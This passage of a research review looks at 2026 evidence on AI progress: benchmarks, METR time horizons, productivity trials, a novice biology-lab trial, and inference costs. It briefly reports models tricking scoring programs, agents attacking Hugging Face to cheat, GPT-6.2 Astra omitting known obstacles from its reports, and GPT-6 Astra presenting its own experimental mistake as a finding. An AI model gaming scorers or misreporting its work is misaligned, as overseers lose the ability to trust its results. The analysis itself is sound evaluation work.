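The improvement continued into November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 per cent on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, compared with 56.3 per cent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 65.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, according to *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* in the Hindustan Times. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and claimed in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of scientific work. Three days later, METR published new results in a post by Kinniment,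 Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure".

It is less clear whether progress has also sped up recently. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Epoch's straight line for public models shows no acceleration, partly because METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz takes the acceleration very seriously, but concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from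 a jump at Mythos. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Outsiders can therefore check that public models are improving quickly, but they have to trust METR's estimate that the pace has recently doubled.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

A rising score can mean that models have seen the answers. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The company found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent), or about one in six of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September, which makes it less likely that OpenAI was just excusing a disappointing score.

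These faults push scores in opposite directions. Faulty tests can lower scores by failing correct solutions that take an unexpected approach. Memorization can raise them, because a model can pass even these tests by reproducing the original programmer's solution without working out the problem. Near the top of the scale, a higher score on SWE-bench Verified may therefore reflect more memorization rather than better programming.

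Testers can guard against memorisation by keeping their problems private. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-made data and tests, made a private, extended version of GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations. Opus 5 scored 85.6 per cent on the public version and 62.9 per cent on Mercor's, while Grok 4.6 scored 86.0 and 61.8 per cent. Of the five models listed, Fable 5 scored lowest on the public version, at 78.6 per cent, but highest on Mercor's, at 65.3 per cent.

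Mercor sells tests, so it benefits if people distrust the public ones. Its new tasks may also simply be harder, which would lower every model's score. Harder tasks might also explain part of the change in ranking, because four of the five models were within two points of one another on the public version. Still, a buyer who relied on the public scores would have ranked Fable 5 last.

Memorisation explains a high score on an old public test much better than it explains the whole trend. On chemistry and biology questions that AISI wrote and keeps private, models also went from scoring below experts with doctorates to scoring well above them. Epoch relies on many public benchmarks, so it cannot avoid memorisation completely. It warns that developers can optimise for particular tests, and that makers of open-weight models seem to do so more aggressively. A cheap open model that appears to have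 caught up with a closed one may therefore still be some way behind.

### One model with two scores

GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. It scored 62.7 per cent when ARC Prize used the standard scaffold that it uses for every developer's models, and 99.9 per cent when ARC Prize used a scaffold with features that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view as it works. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that the model had reached artificial general intelligence.

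The higher score may reflect ordinary use better if OpenAI's products preserve a model's reasoning from one step to the next, as the software company MindStudio points out. But MindStudio also notes that OpenAI's launch chart compared the 99.9 per cent with older models' results under less favourable conditions. The 62.7 per cent score is the better measure of how much models improved between March and September, though the 99.9 per cent may reasonably matter more to someone deciding whether to buy OpenAI's service.

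Scaffolds also made a large difference before ARC-AGI-3. AISI reported that on SWE-bench in late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised the top model's average success rate by almost 40 per cent compared with a basic scaffold. The newest model with a basic scaffold often did worse than an older model with a good one. When a trend line mixes results from different scaffolds, some of the apparent progress in models can therefore come from programmers' improvements to the scaffolds, although customers benefit either way.

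Safeguards can make a model's scores too low. When Fable 5 came out, its filters flagged some harmless test questions, and the system either refused to answer or handed the question to the older Opus 4.8. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators counted refusals as failures, while others tried to measure the model without the refusals. In tests by the research company Artificial Analysis, Opus 4.8 took over on roughly 8 per cent of tasks. Counting refusals as failures measures what a customer gets but understates what the model can do, and an attacker who got past the filters would have the model's full ability.

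OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, but the two scores covered different numbers of tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard left out nine on which a fallback model was used. If Fable scored 50 per cent on its 113 tasks, for example, full marks on the other nine would raise its score to 53.7 per cent, and no marks would lower it to 46.3. In this example, the missing tasks could account for much of Astra's lead but could not reverse it.

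### What a 16-hour horizon means

A 50 per cent horizon can give a very flattering impression of a model, because few employers would keep a worker who failed half the time. If each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would have odds of 2 to 1 at 8 hours and 4 to 1 at 4 hours. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80 per cent chance, so its 80 per cent horizon would be 4 hours. Its horizon would be about 50 minutes at 95 per cent success and about 10 minutes at 99 per cent.

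The slope in this example is invented, and real models have different slopes. But two people could correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one wants a machine that can work for two days without supervision and the other wants one that almost never makes a mistake.

METR also publishes 80 per cent horizons, and these have been growing quickly too. If the slope of the success curve stays the same, the 80 per cent horizon is always a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, so both double at the same rate. A stricter standard would then make each model look weaker without making progress look slower. METR's use of 50 per cent is also statistically defensible, because testers need far fewer attempts to estimate the middle of the curve than to tell 98 per cent success from 99.

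A more serious problem is that very long horizons are hard to measure. A tester can find the task length at which a model fails half the time only if the model fails a good number of tasks, and METR's suite had few tasks long enough that the best models failed them. METR therefore calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable and reported only a minimum for Mythos Preview. Its November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

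Cheating makes the estimates even less reliable. In June, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated. A model cheats if, for example, it tricks the scoring program instead of completing the task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat in this way. The two estimates are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress at the recent pace.

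The lower figure is the better guide to how useful the model is, because a customer who asks for a working program gains nothing from a forged test result. But finding a weakness in the scorer can take skill, and the lower figure may understate the danger of a model that uses this skill without permission. METR did not consider its June figures robust, and a chart that includes only one of them doesn't show how much the model's score depends on exploiting the scorer.

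### How forecasts turned out

Sceptical forecasts of benchmark scores have done badly. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of experts to predict developments in AI. In 2026 it reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Among panellists who expect artificial general intelligence this century, the median date is 2050. Underestimating progress on benchmarks doesn't prove that this date is too late, because the panel's definition requires a system to beat most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and no benchmark covers close to that range of work.

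Company forecasts have sometimes overestimated the pace of progress. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Anthropic says that in May 2026, eight months after that period ended, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software. The forecast was far off on timing, especially since Anthropic probably uses Claude more than most companies do, though a sceptic in March 2025 might not have expected 80 per cent either.

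The best-known forecast from outside the companies is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In its scenario, AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that both this scenario and extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of the tasks AI can complete in real research. He says that, in OpenAI's data on its own work, the length of task its models complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than either predicted. Mowshowitz, however, thinks METR's study of Anthropic shows that events are several months ahead of the scenario.

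Naam and Mowshowitz can both be right, because they measure different things. Naam looks at the length of messy research tasks that models complete inside a company, and Mowshowitz at how fast scores on well-defined tests improve. Naam's case has one strength that is unusual in this debate. OpenAI and Google published the unflattering data themselves, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted to exaggerate their models' abilities. But the companies chose what to record, and June to October is a short period. If Naam is right, the scenario's main error was the assumption that better test scores would carry over to real work.

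### From scores to work and harm

METR's November update suggests why benchmark gains might not carry over to other work. It included tasks that require judgment, such as designing new tests for AI models. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers. This is much easier in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, than in choosing a research direction that may take years to produce results. Benchmark makers also prefer tasks that a computer can mark, so their tests favour the skills that this training improves most.

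Scores are lower on tests with human judges, but they are rising too. In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and people judge whether a paying client would accept the results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects when the benchmark came out, and that Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent. The newer models also had better scaffolds, which probably explains some of the gain.

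In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch had little reason to undermine its own index, so this is good evidence that a very high score does not make a model a satisfactory colleague. In February, Epoch AI concluded that even benchmarks designed to reflect paid work consist of tasks too self-contained to show whether AI could take over a whole job. In most jobs, someone first has to find out what the task is, often from a colleague who has not fully explained it.

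The trend lines are strong evidence that models keep getting better at well-defined tasks with checkable answers, and that the companies did not invent this improvement. They are much weaker evidence about danger. The 50 per cent horizon may matter more to an attacker who can retry cheaply than to an employer.

But a general index mixes harmless skills with harmful ones, so a model could gain ten points just by getting better at mathematics and spreadsheets. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its field, so a model that was excellent at writing exploits but poor at everything else might get an unremarkable score. Epoch's separate cybersecurity index includes tests that the general one leaves out, which makes it a better starting point for anyone worried about attacks.

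## Trials and field data: what models change when people use them

Benchmarks leave out the person who gives the model its task and checks the answer. To measure uplift, the difference a model makes to what someone can do, researchers have to compare people who have the model with similar people who don't. The most reliable method is a randomised trial, in which researchers assign the model at random, so the groups differ in other ways only by chance. Trials are slow and expensive, though, and the models are usually out of date by the time results appear.

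### Programmers with and without AI

METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When they could use AI, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

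Tasks took the programmers 19 per cent longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

The slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent, and it applies to tools that are now outdated. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake. The programmers' misjudgment of how the tools affected their speed is more likely to have persisted. If experienced programmers can get the direction of the effect wrong, testimonials from enthusiastic users, including those who work at AI companies, are poor evidence of how much time a model saves. METR still ran a survey on the subject in 2026, but warned that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative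 questions accurately.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the ten programmers who returned from the first trial were 18 per cent faster with AI, and the 47 new ones were 4 per cent faster. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9 per cent, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation further.

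A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if a few tasks are left out. Suppose a programmer has eight five-hour jobs that AI shortens by 5 per cent and two 20-hour jobs that AI cuts to 2 hours each. All ten jobs would take 80 hours by hand and 42 with AI, a saving of 48 per cent. If the programmer submits only the eight five-hour jobs, the trial measures a saving of 5 per cent.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, tried to correct for the missing people and tasks and estimated a speed-up of about 20 per cent, but it deliberately used assumptions that favoured AI. The refusals show that programmers value AI a great deal, but not that it speeds them up, since the programmers in the first trial also valued a tool that was slowing them down.

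### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant trial for claims about danger, which took place in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

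Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a type of virus used in gene therapy. Nobody taught them how to use the equipment or told them which materials to choose. The main measure was whether they completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the participants with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three, as did five of those without it (6.6 per cent).

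The AI group did somewhat better at the intermediate steps. In that group, 68.8 per cent grew the cells successfully, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, and they did it about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis designed after the results were known, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

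The main result is less reassuring than it sounds, because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial would have found no effect about 64 per cent of the time even if AI had doubled the odds of success, and about 95 per cent of the time if AI had made no difference. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should therefore lower the probability of a doubling from 50 per cent to about 40.

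The result is also hard to apply to later models. The models in the trial often recommended the wrong DNA sequences or materials. Better models may have fixed that, but they probably can't do as much for a novice whose hands shake or who contaminates the cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate, partly because more skilled users or specialised software could get more out of the same models.

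But the trial doesn't justify assuming that newer models are dangerous, either. Models in 2025 already outperformed experts on written biology tests, and that advantage did not carry over to laboratory work, so a higher written score in 2026 is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the model. OpenAI's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, puts GPT-6.2 Astra in the company's "High" category for biological and chemical capabilities. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of this kind with a 2026 model, so how much these models help a novice is unknown.

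### More code, but how much more software?

Field data cover far more people and newer models than the trials do, but the workers in them were not randomly assigned to use AI. The most enthusiastic workers tend to start first, and they may already have been the most productive.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The technology chief measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that have been added to the shared code, usually after colleagues review them. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools, so AI should have been as likely to double output there as anywhere.

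The average programmer produced 44.3 pull requests a month in April 2026, 2.09 times as many as the 21.2 in early 2025, but not all of the increase came from AI. Researchers compared each programmer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change in output over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods put the average effect of adopting AI at about 14 and 18 per cent. Neither estimate is clearly distinguishable from zero, but both methods understate a gain that grows with use.

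The typical pull request at this company got larger, which suggests that people weren't inflating the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The study therefore gives good evidence that AI helped people write more code, but it did not measure whether the code was worth writing.

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. A larger share of the reviewers' approvals also came without a comment. AI took over much of the reviewing. The company had to reverse about the same share of changes as before, which suggests that quality did not fall sharply, though some damage, such as code that nobody understands, would take longer to appear.

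Adopting AI also raised output much more in newer code. The gain was 44 per cent in collections of code created since 2022 but only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller figure could be chance. This may help explain the result of METR's first trial, in which programmers worked on mature projects they knew very well. It also means that a company's demonstration of AI on a new program can be accurate even if programmers who maintain old ones accurately report less benefit.

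Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* If both figures applied to the same programmers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra work may have made the releases better. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value, since people do not need more apps just because programmers can write them faster.

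The evidence on earnings is weaker still. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey reported that 40 per cent of companies with more than a billion dollars in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on earnings stayed at 37 per cent. If AI were already transforming most businesses, that share should have risen. However, it doesn't measure whether the effect grew at companies that already had one, and few companies can separate AI's contribution to earnings from other factors. McKinsey had little reason to hide the result, since it sells advice to companies that have bought AI and not yet profited from it.

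### Giving AI the whole task

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own work by giving them regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marking the results against the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

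That is further from an acceptable result than it sounds, because the missing requirements may be the hardest. In one trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A manager reading the report would have to catch the mistake, which could take nearly as long as running the experiment.

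Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newer models also fell short. It came out on the same day that OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra "sets a new quality bar for AI in complex professional work". Both statements can be true, because a model can be better at professional work than any earlier AI and still not be good enough to do it alone. OpenAI's advertisement compares the model only with other AI.

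Epoch's scores may also make progress look slower than it is. Epoch removed one task, which was to make a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks as models learn to do them, the average score on the remaining tasks will stay below 100 per cent however much of Epoch's work AI takes over.

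A broader test suggests that partial success is common. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) at MIT collected more than 17,000 evaluations from workers who judged AI on over 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. They found that performance was high and improving rapidly across a wide range of work. Bove (2026) summarizes the results less favorably in the Fortune article *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks*, writing that AI is still just "minimally sufficient" most of the time. That may be enough for a routine internal memo, but a law firm could not charge much for work of that quality.

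### What AI companies report about their own work

Large gains should be easiest to find at AI companies, whose staff know the models well and get them first. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that the vast majority of people he meets at the leading companies now write code entirely through AI. Clark is also the former OpenAI policy director who defended the GPT-2 release.

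The 80 per cent figure is plausible, because AI wrote about 90 per cent of pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied. But that company's output rose to only about 1.5 or 2 times its earlier level. AI writing four-fifths of the code does not mean that engineers are five times as productive, because someone still has to decide what the code should do and check whether it does.

The figure is not typical of the field, either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers, and found traces of AI in 17 per cent of recent pull requests. The true share must be higher, because programmers can use AI without leaving a trace.

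Anthropic says Claude "leads" part of its AI research and development under human supervision. It put the share at 26 per cent in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. The share can also rise because Claude does work that would not otherwise have happened. If a team that runs three experiments a month has Claude lead a fourth that nobody had time for, Claude leads a quarter of the experiments, but the original three get done no faster.

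Outsiders can't check the 26 per cent, but they have tested whether AI can lead a research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have memorised the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the unpublished papers rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same result.

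Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models have come out since. The result also doesn't contradict Anthropic, because Claude could lead a quarter of the company's projects if those were the well-defined ones. Still, it suggests that "leads" means much less than choosing a question and knowing when the answer is wrong. In an October post subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about whether AI can automate AI research.

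OpenAI's figures also show the need for supervision. In September the company said it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks lasting a few days. But Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model is the company's first public one to be rated "High" for AI self-improvement, and it is more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. Because of these omissions, the model needs more supervision as its tasks get longer.

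AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, to explain why overall progress might not have sped up even if AI were already doing much of the research. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by 1/((1 − p) + p/s). Suppose programming takes 60 per cent of a project's time and AI makes it a hundred times faster. The whole project then speeds up by only 1/(0.4 + 0.006), or about 2.5 times, because the other 40 per cent takes as long as before.

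Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR later estimated a doubling, but its estimate covers only three months and well-defined tasks. Anthropic's published figures on code and research are probably accurate, but they measure how much of the work involves AI, and the company's pace has risen far less than those figures.

### Weak models or slow adoption?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who co-wrote the study by Kirgis and colleagues, have long argued that AI capability and adoption move at different speeds. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and people's use of those products. A better model can come out every few months, but a hospital that wants to use it may have to test it, retrain its staff, satisfy its lawyers and change who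 signs off on a diagnosis, and these steps don't go faster because the next model scores higher.

This has happened before. He and colleagues point out that the large investments in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only when firms also reorganised their work. Early in that period, it would have been wrong either to conclude from the disappointing figures that computers were useless or to promise immediate results.

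The weakness of this argument is that a company can excuse any disappointing result by saying customers need more time. One test is to look at willing users who have already had time and face few obstacles. They should be getting large gains if slow adoption is the problem, but should fall short of the company's claims if it has overstated what its models can do.

Data from the software company support the first explanation for AI as an assistant. Output there rose by about 12 per cent when a programmer started using AI, but the estimated gain grew to 1.51 times after three months and 1.99 times after nine. A useless tool sold on hype would have produced excitement at first and disappointment later. Some of the growth may have come from better models released during those months, because the study could not separate their effect from that of practice. Either way, anyone who judged the tools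 by the firm's earnings in the first month would have badly underestimated them.

Epoch's tests support the second explanation when AI is meant to replace a worker. Epoch wanted the models to succeed well enough to hand over the work, supplied what they needed and marked the results itself, so slow adoption can't explain the failures. The same is true of the research projects that the papers' authors rejected. A company is therefore overstating what its model can do now if it says the model can do a professional's job unaided. The evidence gives much stronger support to the claim that a model can make many professionals faster.

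### Predictions about jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise American unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. By the end of the first of those years, in May 2026, neither had happened. That August, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published an update of their employment data with a title beginning *No Widespread Displacement*.

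The same data give Amodei some support, though, and are some evidence against the view that AI would have no effect on jobs. Employment among people aged 22 to 25, the entry-level workers he was talking about, was 19 per cent below that of their peers in the occupations most exposed to AI. That is far less than half, and AI may not have caused all of it, since companies also cut junior hiring when money is tight.

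Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, made a stronger claim in February 2026, telling the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks that white-collar workers do at a computer within 12 to 18 months, or between February and August 2027. Researchers at Berkeley built a benchmark to check predictions that AI agents would surpass people in almost all jobs by 2026 or 2027. The agents completed about one in four tasks taken from professionals' real work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. For Suleyman to be right, models would have to improve very quickly, and companies would have to adopt them almost as quickly.

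Even a model that could do most computer tasks would not eliminate most jobs. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* reports being very impressed with Fable 5.2 in use before its launch, and considers it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. But it notes that this definition excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. For example, an accountant whose software prepares the accounts still has to get missing receipts from the client.

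Amodei's forecast gave a range of one to five years, which ends in May 2030. The forecast would be correct if the danger arrived at either end of that range, but a graduate deciding what to study would need to know whether to expect it in one year or five.

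## How fast the cost of running a given capability falls

People who say AI is rapidly getting cheaper and people who say it is getting more expensive can both be right, because they mean different prices. The price of the newest model is what a customer pays for the best performance on sale. The price of a given capability is the least a customer can pay, using any model available at the time, to reach a fixed level of performance, such as 75 per cent on a certain science exam. That price can fall steeply even in a year when the newest model costs more than its predecessor.

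### Tokens, tasks and hardware

Sellers advertise a price per token, but customers mostly care about the price of a finished task. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens to answer a question, while a new one costs $4 per million but uses 20,000 tokens, including its reasoning. The price per token has fallen by 60 per cent, but the cost of an answer has risen from 2 cents to 8.

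The cost of running an AI agent is even harder to predict from list prices. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of programming tasks at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. At a low reasoning setting, about 90 per cent of the tokens were cached input, meaning text the model had already processed at an earlier step, which the seller charges much less for. Output made up under 4 per cent of the tokens but 54 per cent of the cost.

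Failed attempts cost money too. On one task in that study, the model succeeded 47 per cent of the time at the low setting when given only the original bug report, compared with 99 per cent at higher settings. If each low-setting attempt cost 10 cents, a success would cost about 21 cents on average, and someone would still have to identify the failed attempts.

A model with a very low price per token may fit on a laptop or fill a rack of chips in a data centre, so you can't infer the hardware it needs from its price.

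### Why a cheap model can be too big for a home computer

The number of bytes of memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes, and one with a trillion needs about 500. A good graphics card for a home computer has 24 or 32 gigabytes.

Running the model also takes working memory, because the software stores some intermediate results for every token in the conversation. Suppose a 32-billion-parameter model has 64 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number. That comes to about a quarter of a megabyte per token, so a conversation of 32,000 tokens takes up another 8.4 gigabytes. The total is then slightly more than a 24-gigabyte card can hold, although the model seemed to fit comfortably before.

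Computation, however, depends on the active parameters, so the trillion-parameter model needs no more computation per token than the smaller model if only 32 billion of its parameters are active. A seller can therefore charge a low price per token by keeping the large model on a group of data-centre chips and sharing it among thousands of customers, while a home user needs 500 gigabytes of memory to run it for one person.

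Keeping the weights on an ordinary disk doesn't help much, because the computer has to read the active weights for each token, and in this example they take up 16 gigabytes. A graphics card that reads 1,000 gigabytes a second could do this about 60 times a second. A disk that reads 5 gigabytes a second would need more than three seconds per token, or nearly two hours for an answer of 2,000 tokens. At that speed, an agent that had to write a million tokens would take over a month. Software can speed this up by keeping frequently used weights in faster memory.

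### What makes inference cheaper

Better chips are the most obvious cause. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips grew to a majority of new spending. At that average rate, the cost of a fixed amount of computation falls by about a third a year, far too slowly to explain the price falls reported for AI.

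Inference also depends on how quickly chips read memory and pass data to each other, so measuring computation alone can miss part of the improvement. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference, the long multi-step work that agents do, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times.

Quantization means storing the weights less precisely. Developers often train a model with 16 bits per weight, which allows 65,536 different values. To reduce this to 4 bits, software finds the range of each small group of weights and rounds each weight to one of 16 evenly spaced values. If the values are a tenth apart, for example, a weight of 0.4327 becomes 0.4. The software also stores the spacing for each group. With 32 weights to a group and 16 bits for the spacing, each weight takes 4.5 bits on average, so the 32-billion-parameter model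 takes 18 gigabytes instead of 16, compared with 64 at 16 bits per weight.

The rounding errors usually do little harm because each output depends on many weights and the errors partly cancel, but rounding too coarsely makes the model worse. Quantization also speeds up the model because the chip reads less data for each token. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run quantized models on consumer hardware.

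Developers can also build a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a routing network picks a few of them for each token, so the model can have far fewer active parameters than total ones. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), improvements to this design and two other techniques helped the Chinese company DeepSeek train the best open model of its time with a tenth of the computation used for the next best, Meta's Llama 3. One of those two techniques, multi-head latent attention, compresses the working memory described above.

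Distillation produces a smaller model with much of a larger one's skill. The developer has the large model answer a huge number of questions, then trains the small one to give the same answers. If the developer has access to the large model's probabilities for every possible next token, the small model can also learn from those, including which wrong answers were nearly right. The small model is cheap to run, but its price per token doesn't show how much it cost to train the large one.

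A developer can also train a small model for much longer than would normally be worthwhile. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that ten to a hundred times more training computation can cut inference computation about tenfold. Suppose a developer would otherwise spend $1 million to train a model and $100 million to run it. If ten times the training is enough, the total falls from $101 million to $20 million. If it takes a hundred times, the total rises to $110 million. The trade therefore makes most sense for models with very many users. Better training data and methods also reduce the running cost, because a smaller model can then reach the same level without the extra training.

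Batching is the main reason data centres can run models so much more cheaply than home computers. A chip spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, and once it has fetched them it can use them to produce tokens for many customers at once. If it produces a token for each of 100 customers, the fetching cost per token is one per cent of what it would be for a single customer. Somebody chatting with a model at home uses a batch of one, so even if the model fits on their computer, they may pay more per token than a company charges, especially once the price of the computer is counted.

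Finally, sellers can simply charge less. In Epoch AI's price data, GPT-3's price fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $20 in September 2022, while its benchmark score stayed the same. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks. A price cut can reflect lower costs, thinner profits or a willingness to lose money to win customers, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

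### The published estimates

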